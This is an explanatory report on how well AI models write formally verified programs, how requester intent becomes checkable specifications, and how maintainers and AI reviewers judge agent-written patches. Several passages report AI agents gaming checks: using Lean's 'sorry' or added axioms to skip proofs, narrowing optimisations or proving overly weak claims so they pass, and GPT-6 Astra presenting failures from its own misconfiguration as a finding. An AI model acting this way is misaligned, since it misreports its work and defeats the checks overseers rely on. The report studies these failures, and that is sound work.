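Weak specifications may be a cause, but so may mistakes in converting the Dafny code to Rust, in the test set-up or in the tests themselves. The study did not separate these causes. Even when a verified program passed its tests, its specification was often inadequate. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed their hidden tests, only 535 had specifications that also passed when the researchers tested them against examples.

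### How well do models write verified programs?

Models have become much better at writing proofs during 2026, but the results depend heavily on what else they have to write.

| Benchmark | What the model writes | Earlier result | Newest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina (189 short Lean tasks) | Proof | 4.9% (2025) | 100% proved or refuted (Claude Fable 5, October 2026) |
| Verina | Program and proof | 25.4% (nine models of 2025 combined) | 77.2% (GPT-5.5, August 2026) |
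| VeriContest (about 1,000 contest problems in Rust) | Proof | 14.0% (GPT-5.5, May 2026) | 100% (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | Specification, program and proof | 5.5% (GPT-5.5, May 2026) | 7.8% (Claude Opus 4.7, November 2026) |

EasyProver, a system from Amazon Web Services, achieved the 100% on Verina. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. An agent hands parts of a proof to other agents, which can do the same, and Lean checks the result. Some of the supplied programs violate their specifications, so a refutation also counts as a success. In 2025, a system from the company Harmonic had already resolved 183 of the tasks, proving 160 and refuting 23.

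Ganguly and colleagues then built a harder set by having agents write Rust programs, translating these into Lean and generating statements about them. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. The programs use fixed-size machine integers, so a proof may have to show that no addition exceeds the maximum value.

The 25.4% on Verina comes from Vericoding, a larger collection of verification tasks in Dafny, Rust and Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the nine models together solved 12.9% of another Lean subset and 44.2% of a third. Dafny was easier for them. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best model in the Vericoding study scored about 89% on DafnyBench, up from 68% in the original DafnyBench study. However, DafnyBench only tests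 whether a model can restore missing annotations to an existing program.

*VeriContest* (2026) supplies expert-reviewed specifications, so researchers can test each part of the work separately. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92.2% of the descriptions and adequate specifications for 48.3%, but it produced an acceptable proof for 14.0% of the supplied programs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems, at a median cost of $1.20 each.

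The two results are not directly comparable because GPT-5.5 had one attempt at a proof in Verus, while Opus 5.5 worked in Lean, had tools and could submit up to 40 times. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. Letting the model see the verifier's errors and try again may thus account for much of the improvement since May. The original Verus proofs had been public for months, so the model may have seen them in training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed. Serbanuta and colleagues' company, Asymptotic, develops the verifier used for the Lean proofs.

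Neither run required the model to write the specification. The newest result for the whole task, 7.8%, comes from VCG with an older model, so it does not show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

Larger programs are harder still. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 Lean projects adapted from real software and asked them to write both the code and the proofs in 90 minutes. GPT-5.5 satisfied 87.3% of the specifications but completed 27 of the projects. The rest often depended on a shared fact about the whole project that the agent had not found. Li and colleagues had agents plan the program and proof together, which raised solve rates on every benchmark they tried. But on tasks drawn from 108 real libraries, the best result was 22.2%, with Claude Opus 4.7.

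### What must be trusted

Every machine-checked proof relies on a checker. Lean's kernel is small, and anyone with the proof file can recheck it. A Verus result depends on a solver's output, and Serbanuta and colleagues point out that nobody can recheck that output outside Verus.

An agent may also try to avoid the proof. Lean accepts the word `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof, and an agent could add an axiom that assumes what it was supposed to prove. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore allow only Lean's three standard axioms and require the theorem to match the original exactly. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) also check that the agent has not dropped or altered any theorem. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unsatisfied in *Vero*, the grader rejected 14% for cheating.

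If the proof is about a translation of the program, the translation has to be right too. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of their Lean programs on 19,555 test cases, and all results matched those of the original Rust. But for 27 problems they first had to rewrite part of the code or specification, for example by replacing a floating-point square root with an integer one. They justified these changes mostly with tests and review.

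Compiling the program is another translation that can introduce mistakes. Verifying the compiler helps, but parts of it may remain unverified. Claude Code wrote Axon, a compiler for a small language similar to Fortran, in Lean under human supervision. Axon's proofs cover only the steps between reading the source text and printing assembly code, the textual form of the machine's instructions. They also assume that a formal model correctly describes what each instruction does.

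In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) tested the printer and this model by generating random sequences of 6 to 32 instructions, running each on the model and on a real processor, and comparing the results. Of the first 8,200 sequences, 82% revealed a defect.

Repair agents found five underlying faults. Three were in the printer, one was in the model and one affected both. In one, the printer always used the same register, regardless of which one the instruction specified. In another, the model compared floating-point numbers as if their bits were integers, which reversed the order of negative numbers. That is a model gap, because the proofs held for the model but the real processor behaved differently.

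Each sequence contained many randomly chosen instructions, so a few faults could affect most of the sequences. The 82% therefore does not mean that Axon would miscompile 82% of ordinary programs. After repairs costing $19.19, testing another 4,600 sequences revealed no defects. Rinard also printed randomly generated source programs and had Axon's parser read them back. All 13.77 million initially failed, apparently because nobody had tested the source printer and the parser together.

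### What a proof costs

Axon checks the results of most of its optimisations, the changes that make a program run faster, rather than verifying the optimisations themselves. Each of these optimisations produces a certificate that its result is equivalent to the original, and a verified checker accepts or rejects it. If the checker rejects the certificate, the compiler discards that change and continues. This happened when a faulty optimisation stored two values in the same register, so that one overwrote the other. The checker has also rejected valid certificates, and seven of the 13 repairs in the first round of testing changed it for that reason.

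In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), Rinard had Claude Opus 4.7 build three optimisations with certificates and then fully verified versions of the same three.

| Optimisation | Agent's time, with certificates | Agent's time, fully verified | Lines of proof added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove code that can never run | 18 minutes | 5 hours 58 minutes | 4,348 |
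| Also remove values that nothing uses | 1 hour 5 minutes | 8 hours 11 minutes | 8,158 |
| Calculate constants in advance | 1 hour 10 minutes | 9 hours 40 minutes | 6,131 |

Verifying the optimisations took 8 to 20 times as long as using certificates. The ratio falls to about four if the certificate method's total includes the work of improving the certificate checker, which other optimisations can reuse. The agent also repeatedly tried to narrow the verified optimisations to make them easier to prove, and it chose slower algorithms. On the program that took longest to compile, the verified method for calculating constants took almost ten times as long as the certificate method, including the time to check the certificate. On many short programs, the verified method was faster because it had no certificate to check.

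AI can write proofs in far less time than human experts, who have spent years on verified compilers. Kan and colleagues removed the proofs of 4,257 theorems from Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, and had Opus 4.7 write new ones. It proved them all in about 380 hours, an average of just over five minutes each. A difficult Iris theorem can take an expert days. But experts had already stated every theorem, so Opus 4.7 did not have to decide what to prove.

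### Six repaired bugs in Lean

Formal specifications can also expose bugs in software used in coding benchmarks. Amrollahi and colleagues took six SWE-bench bugs, two each from the Python projects SymPy, scikit-learn and Astropy. For each bug, they modelled the relevant code in Lean as it stood before and after the developers' repair, and wrote a specification from the bug report. In every case, the buggy code passed the project's tests, but the specification distinguished it from the repaired code.

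One bug was in a SymPy function that generates derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave nothing in its original position. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the original. Tests on sorted lists could not reveal the bug because the copy was the same as the original. For the list [1, 0], the only derangement is [0, 1], but the function accepted [1, 0] because it differs from the sorted copy, [0, 1], in both positions.

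The specification allows the function to accept a candidate only if the candidate differs from the original list at every position. Amrollahi and colleagues proved that the repaired code meets this requirement for every list, and used the counterexample 1, 0 to prove that the old code does not. A function that rejected every candidate would also meet it, because the researchers wrote the specification to catch this one bug.

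An ordinary test on the list 1, 0 would also have caught the bug. The specification covers every other list too, but the people who wrote it already knew what had gone wrong, so this does not show that they would have written the right specification beforehand. They also chose the six clearest examples from about twenty attempts. Some of the other attempts relied on assumptions that did not hold in the rest of the project.

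### Should benchmarks require proofs?

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should supplement tests with tasks that require proofs. They worry that tests check only a sample of a program's behaviour, and that models trained on test scores may learn to pass the tests without writing correct code. A specification is also easier to inspect than the intention behind a collection of tests, because reviewers cannot dispute what it literally states, though they can disagree about whether it is the right rule.

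They also argued that leading models already passed nearly all the tests but could prove little. That is much less true after the October results on Verina and VeriContest. Proof benchmarks can also become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models, although a proof still provides information about the program itself.

The most obvious objection is the effort of writing specifications. Amrollahi and colleagues reply that each one has to be written only once for a benchmark and can then be used for every model. Their six formalisations had a median length of 28 lines. That excludes discarded attempts, and a specification for one known bug is much shorter than one for everything a program should do. A company writing new software would also reuse each specification less often than a benchmark does.

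Some requirements may be missing from the specification. Li and colleagues found that agents could satisfy Verina's specifications with impractically slow programs, so they added written instructions about the algorithm. In *Vero*, agents sometimes replaced an efficient method with a simpler one because it was easier to prove, a choice that a benchmark rewards if it scores only the proof. The resulting programs met the specification, and Ye and colleagues regard them as correct, but a customer who needed the original speed would disagree.

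The code around a verified function can also fail, as Axon's parser and printer did. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have the tools to verify typical SWE-bench patches, which can involve several files, stored data and concurrent operations. *Vero* covers whole projects but leaves out most concurrent systems because they are difficult to translate into Lean.

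## How can the requester's intent be turned into something checkable?

A proof does not close the requirement gap between the specification and what the requester wanted. A team can narrow this gap by asking the requester about particular cases and by testing the specification much as it tests a program. Sometimes an existing program already does what the requester wants and can serve as the specification.

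### Asking about cases where programs disagree

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a system that asks the requester to judge examples. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests for one request. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate, then shows the requester the test that splits the candidates most evenly. The requester marks the expected result as right, wrong or undefined (for an input the program need not handle). TiCoder discards the candidates that contradict the answer and chooses another test.

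A test splits the candidate programs into those that pass and those that fail, and its score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. An even split scores 1 and removes half the candidates whichever way the requester answers. Suppose a model writes six programs for "10% off orders over $100". Three use `>`, two use `>=`, and one takes 10% off only the part of the total above $100.

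| Proposed test | Three with `>` | Two with `>=` | One that discounts only the excess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $50 order costs $50 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0/6 = 0 |
| A $100 order costs $100 | Pass | Fail | Pass | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| A $150 order costs $135 | Pass | Pass | Fail | 1/5 = 0.2 |

TiCoder first shows the shop owner a test for the $100 order. If the owner approves it, TiCoder removes the two programs with `>=`. It then shows a test for the $150 order, and approval removes the program that discounts only the excess. The owner can keep both approved tests and rerun them after later changes. But TiCoder never shows a test for returned goods, because all six programs ignore returns and such a test would not separate them.

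In a user study, 15 programmers each had to pick the right program from a list of five. The four wrong programs contained real mistakes by GPT-3.5. Participants succeeded 40% of the time without help and 84% of the time when they first judged two tests as right or wrong. When they had to supply the expected outputs themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without help. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls all the participants professional developers, but the study lists nine of the 15 as academics.

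Answering the tests correctly shortened the list to three or four programs, but this alone would raise the chance of guessing the right one only from 20% to between 25% and 33%. The researchers gave participants a clear description of each task and answered questions about it. The study therefore shows that examples help people recognise a program that fits a known intent, but it doesn't show that examples reveal what people haven't thought about.

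People also make mistakes when they judge examples. In one test, the task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone accepted the right answer, 0, when TiCoder displayed it, but half of those who had to work it out answered 3. Some people might therefore have accepted 3 if TiCoder had displayed it instead. A single wrong answer removes every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip questions.

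They also estimated how much the questions would help if every answer were correct, by having a hidden correct program answer instead of a person. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, GPT-4's top-ranked program was correct on 67% of tasks with no questions, 82% after one question and only 84% after five. An earlier TiCoder paper, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), needed an average of 1.5 to 1.7 questions to reach a test that matched the user's intent.

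### Clarifying questions from coding agents

Candidate programs can also disagree because one of them has a bug, and a question about a bug wastes the requester's time. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with questions instead of programs. A model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers. It discards any that do not concern the program's behaviour or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs per answer and runs all six on the same inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree on it. *CONTRA* keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.

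In the shop example, CONTRA should discard "Does an order of exactly $100 qualify?" because the word "over" settles it. It could keep "Does the total include goods the customer later returns?" even if every program written from the original request ignored returns.

On a benchmark with known missing details, GPT-5.5's questions covered 37% of the missing details with CONTRA and 15% when a prompt simply let it ask questions. But its share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 56.1% to 57.3%.

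Questions made a much bigger difference in *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. Another model played the client and used the full requirements to answer questions, but only before coding began. The table shows how many tasks passed every acceptance test.

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Full requirements from the start |
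|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Fang and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions, while Li and colleagues compared asking with not asking. The Upwork agents also had to find out basic details, such as how to start the program and how to format its output. An agent that guesses these details wrong can fail the tests even if the rest of its program is right.

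Even with full requirements, both models failed at least a quarter of the tasks. Across nine models, agents that asked questions also misunderstood some answers, wrongly describing between 2.8% and 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that agents' performance often levelled off or declined as they asked more questions, because some answers were irrelevant or unusable. The extra questions also took up more of the user's time.

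### Estimating errors from disagreement alone

Disagreement between programs is informative even if nobody is available to answer questions. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define two probabilities for a model and a task. The error is the chance that a program the model writes gives the wrong output on a randomly chosen input. The incoherence is the chance that two programs it writes independently give different outputs on such an input. They prove that:

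incoherence ≤ 2 × error

If an input has only one right output and two programs disagree on it, at least one of them is wrong. The chance that they disagree, called the incoherence, is therefore at most the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong. Each of those two chances equals the error, so the error is at least half the incoherence.

Suppose 60% of a model's discount programs use `>` and 40% use `>=`. On an order of exactly $100, two randomly chosen programs disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%, so the error on that order is at least half that, or 24%. The actual error is 40% if the owner meant "over $100" and 60% if they meant "$100 or more". The bound is correct under both readings, so it can't be used to tell which one the owner meant.

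If all the programs used `>=`, the incoherence would be zero, but the error on that order could be 100%. The method can't detect any misreading that all the programs share, including a failure to consider returns. The measured incoherence also depends on the choice of inputs. The programs disagree on only one of the 20,001 possible totals from $0 to $200, so the incoherence over all of them is about 0.0024%.

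Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, the newest from mid-2025, on two sets of short Python tasks. Each model wrote ten programs per task, which then ran on 1,000 inputs.

| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with errors on which the programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Average error on all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Average error on tasks with no disagreement | 19% | 5% |

Agreement is therefore a good sign but far from a guarantee. GPT-4o's detection rate on MBPP rose from 72% to 81% when it wrote 50 programs per task instead of ten. It fell to 54% when the model's word choices were less random, because the programs were then more likely to repeat the same mistakes.

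The method never raises a false alarm if each input has exactly one right output, but many requests allow several right outputs. For example, two programs might list the same customers in different orders, and the owner might not care which.

### Testing the specification

A specification can be too strict and reject correct outputs, or too weak and accept wrong ones. Lahiri recommends checking for both before anyone writes the program. The specification should accept an input paired with its correct output and reject the same input paired with an altered output. For example, the rule that the shop must never charge more than the order's total fails the second check because it accepts a charge of $0.

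Papers use conflicting names for these properties. *VeriContest* uses "completeness" to mean rejecting wrong outputs, while *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) uses it to mean accepting right ones.

Many formal postconditions cannot run as written because they make statements about every item in a list or every number in a range. *VeriContest* introduces Post2Exe, a tool that converts a postcondition into an ordinary Rust program that accepts or rejects a given output. *VeriContest* takes correct outputs from verified programs and generates up to ten times as many wrong ones by running deliberately faulty programs or altering the outputs directly. Post2Exe converted 85% of the benchmark's postconditions, and people reviewed the rest.

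The tests found 60 postconditions that were too weak, although experts had already reviewed the specifications. One was for a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, and returns −1 for both if the number is missing. The postcondition accepted −9 and −8 as positions because it did not require each result to be either −1 or at least 0.

Lahiri gives another example of a weakness that experts missed. GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the items that two lists share, and reviewers labelled it "strong". It required every item in the result to be in both lists, but not every shared item to be in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

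These tests are only as reliable as their expected outputs. A benchmark's known solutions can provide those outputs, but for a new request somebody has to decide which outputs are correct. The tests a requester approves in TiCoder could supply some of them.

A specification can also leave out difficult inputs. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to specify and prove the behaviour of small programs. For one loop, GPT-5.6 Luna twice proved a claim that covered only inputs of zero or less. Both proofs were valid, but a separate check for required inputs rejected the claims.

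Zhai and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol audit 24 packages of code, specification and proof. Every proof passed, but half of the packages had a planted defect. The model found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for each rate extends down to 76%. Planted defects may also be easier to find than accidental ones.

### Comparing code, specification and description

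Another check is whether the code, the formal specification and the plain-language description agree. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) checked each pair in both directions, making six checks. Five had GPT-4 rebuild one of the three from another and compared the result with the original. For example, GPT-4 wrote a new specification from the description, and Dafny tried to prove it equivalent to the existing one. The sixth was Dafny's usual proof that the code meets its specification.

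With up to ten attempts at each check, Clover accepted 52 of 60 correct textbook programs and none of 240 altered versions. But in every altered version, at least one of the three parts was still correct, so the parts always disagreed. If the shop's code, specification and description all ignored returns, they could pass all six checks.

### A specification the requester can read

Most shop owners can't read Dafny, so they can't tell whether a specification written in it is right. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal language that resembles English. Its system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language for configuring computers. The requester confirms that a query in the formal language matches what they want, and a verifier checks the generated code against that query.

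Code that installs the Python package NumPy on several machines can fail because it uses the wrong package name for one operating system. Spotting that mistake takes knowledge of the operating system, but the requester only has to confirm that the query is for installing NumPy.

On 21 tasks, the verifier proved correct code correct in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. These figures don't measure how often people notice a wrong query. Councilman and colleagues also accept that a query can leave out part of the intent. "Create a file at /some/path" does not specify the file's contents, its owner or who may read it, so a program can match the query and still create the wrong file. They expect the approach to work better for specialised languages such as Ansible than for general-purpose ones, because the verifier can use knowledge of the field.

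### An existing program as the specification

When a team replaces or translates software, the old program can serve as the specification. It gives an output for every input it handles, so nobody has to interpret a phrase such as "over $100". The team can compare the old and new programs on as many inputs as it likes. Microsoft's ladder for replacing business systems includes this kind of comparison.

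A reference program can also settle a single detail. Zhai and colleagues had a specification for splitting text into words that recognised only four whitespace characters, while standard Python recognises 29. They fixed the specification by choosing particular versions of Python and the Unicode character standard as the reference and comparing results for every possible character. They had to name the versions because a later release might behave differently.

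Comparing a new program with an old one turns the old one's bugs into requirements. If the shop's old program uses `>=`, the comparison will reject a new program that correctly uses `>`. An exact copy of Java's binary search from before it was fixed would still fail on very large lists. Some of the old code's behaviour may also be undefined, as when the C function adds 1 to the largest possible integer.

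A team can reduce this problem by also writing down the intended rule and asking the requester about any case where the old program breaks it. The shop owner might say that charging $90 for a $100 order was always a mistake, or that regular customers now expect that price.

### When people discover what they want from the result

Most of these methods assume that the requester already knows the right answer. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that developers who write code themselves work out what it should do as they go. For a messy real application, writing a complete formal specification first can be harder than writing the program.

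The Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar* also suggest that some requirements emerge late. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from a client's first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. The simulated clients knew every requirement from the start and never changed their minds, so the benchmark doesn't test how agents handle requirements that a client discovers or changes partway through.

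Lahiri agrees that only the user can judge whether a specification is right, but he does not ask for a complete one. He suggests starting with a few tests on which programs are likely to differ, and adding more where reliability matters. Concrete cases may also help people work out what they think. In the TiCoder study, participants without tests struggled to ask about an "increasing contiguous subsequence" until they had made up an example. However, the researchers had set this task, and it was not something the participants wanted for themselves.

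Fang and colleagues also offer a plugin for Claude Code that reports the agent's choices after the work is done, when the requester has a result to react to. In their demonstration, the agent was asked to "Add Brotli decoding support" (Brotli is a compression format), and it enabled every format that an underlying library could detect. The plugin reported this choice and supplied a test that distinguished it from adding Brotli alone.

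Across 40 small tasks, the plugin listed 262 decisions, and 116 of them were missing from the agent's own report. A reviewing model found these from the request and the code, without reading that report. But the plugin can't list a choice that neither model identifies. If both miss returns, the shop owner may not think about them until a customer pays $81 for goods worth $90.

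## What do reviewers reject after the tests have passed?

Reviewers can object to things that nobody wrote a test for. Most projects rely on this and have someone other than the author review a patch before merging it. A study from March 2026 found that maintainers would turn down about half of the AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Some of those patches worked but were badly written. Reviewers also make mistakes, so code review has its own rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

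### Four maintainers and 296 patches

SWE-bench Verified scores a patch only by its hidden tests. To see whether the patches would meet a real project's standards, the researchers recruited two active maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches were written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which were released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

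The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The researchers told them that the patches had passed automated tests and asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. The researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their test pass rates. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

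The adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. Let g be the share of patches that are good enough to merge, and suppose that maintainers accept 68% of those and a fraction b of the rest. The raw acceptance rate is a = 0.68g + b(1 − g), so:

g = (a − b) / (0.68 − b)

If maintainers never accept a bad patch (b = 0), a raw score of 34% becomes 50%, as in the study. If they accept one bad patch in ten, it becomes 41%. The adjusted scores could also be too low, because some maintainers may have recognised the human patches and accepted them for that reason, which would make the 68% baseline too high. The baseline is also imprecise, because it rests on 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would turn a raw 34% into anything from 43% to 63%.

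### Which rejections mean that the code does not work?

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had a core functionality failure, meaning that they did not resolve the issue or had bugs. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. Most of the rest had poor code quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Only the first two reasons concern whether the code works. Suppose an agent copies the discount rule into three parts of the shop's website instead of calling `amount_due` from each. Every customer pays the right price, but a maintainer might still reject the patch, because somebody who later changes the discount to 15% could miss one of the copies. The finding that about half of the patches would not be merged is therefore consistent with the audits that found 11% to 20% of accepted patches wrong.

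The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers found more core failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4's patches were barely more acceptable overall than 3.7 Sonnet's, although more of its rejected patches failed only on quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

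Minor objections don't account for most of the rejections. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and in a separate analysis the researchers counted every patch rated at least 80% of the way there as a success. About 85% of the human patches met this easier standard. After adjustment, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

The comparison with human patches is unequal because each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The researchers think better prompts could fix many of the quality problems, and they do not claim that agents cannot write mergeable code. The maintainers also had no continuous integration, the automatic builds, tests and style checks that projects normally run on every proposed change, so they had to rely more on reading the code. The tasks were small, with human repairs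 averaging about 17 changed lines, and the newest model was more than a year old by December 2026.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5), a difference that is not significant at the usual 5% level. In scikit-learn the trend went the other way. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1).

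### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' standards into a benchmark that can score newer models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' maintainers wrote them, spending over 40 hours on each task. The requests are short, and the agent has to work out the rest from the project's guidelines and code.

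The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning they would not merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets, including lesser ones such as readability.

Two of the grading methods address weaknesses in ordinary tests. One runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they must fail. This exposes tests that would pass even without the agent's fix. The other uses a language model to adapt the hidden tests to the agent's names, so that a good patch does not fail just because a function has a different name. Language models also judge code quality, so their mistakes can affect the scores.

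In one task, the agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages, the warning will split in two. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero even though it behaved correctly.

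Opus 4.8 led the first results in June 2026, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Newer models were scoring considerably higher by October, when Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
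| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The model solutions in version 2.0 change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, a request may mention a bug in one part of the program, and the agent must also fix the same bug in a similar part. Unlike the `LOG_WARNING()` criterion, this one concerns whether the program works. The overall score combines both kinds of criteria, so it doesn't show how many patches were wrong.

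Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode misclassifies 81% fewer solutions than other leading benchmarks. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training on them, so outsiders cannot easily check that figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page describing the earlier version, labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

### Epoch AI's grading of its own work

Epoch AI has graded models by hand on work its staff regularly do, from coding and data analysis to graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported that the leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met Epoch's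 standard for employees.

A score of 65% is still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. The work would have passed a check that only confirmed the experiment ran and produced a report.

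These averages leave out at least one task that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they drop every task that a model masters, the remaining tasks will always make the models look unready. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones, so the averages probably understate their programming ability.

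### What human reviewers miss

The maintainers in the March study rejected 32% of the 47 human patches. If all 47 were sound, that was the maintainers' false rejection rate. But a merged patch may still be faulty. When Cognition audited the original solutions for FrontierCode 2.0, it frequently found subtle cases that they handled wrongly, and one solution had a security hole that the project's maintainers did not know about. Cognition's reference solution differs from the merged one in 80% of the tasks, though not every difference corrects a fault. Some of the rejections in the March study may therefore have been justified.

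Human reviewers are better than AI reviewers at noticing missing content. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI comments on instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a particular project. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of the humans' comments and 5.4% of the AI's, while formatting accounted for 2.8% and 19.0%. In 109 of the 139 cases where both reviewed the same AI-written file, the humans raised a concern that the AI had missed.

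The researchers then gave three AI reviewers the changes from 446 pull requests, with access to the whole repository, and counted how many of 1,912 human concerns they also raised. OpenCode raised 3.9%, Claude 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. The list included only human concerns, so the comparison can't show what the humans overlooked. The gap may be smaller for code, because an AI reviewer can run a program but can't test a page of instructions that way.

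### How many wrong patches does an AI reviewer accept?

Agents can produce patches faster than people can read them, so some teams have another model review each patch before merging it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested such reviewers on 90 Django patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The researchers classified 55 of them as wrong and 35 as correct, using the stronger tests from *SWE-ABS* and their own check of every label. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software runs an AI review on every change.

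The reviewers were three Claude models. Each had the issue, the project's code and the patch, and could write and run its own tests, but had no access to the internet or the benchmark's tests. Each was told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, not for poor style. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

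| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

False alarms were much rarer. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected a correct patch in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. In most of these cases, they objected to behaviour that the developers' own repair shares.

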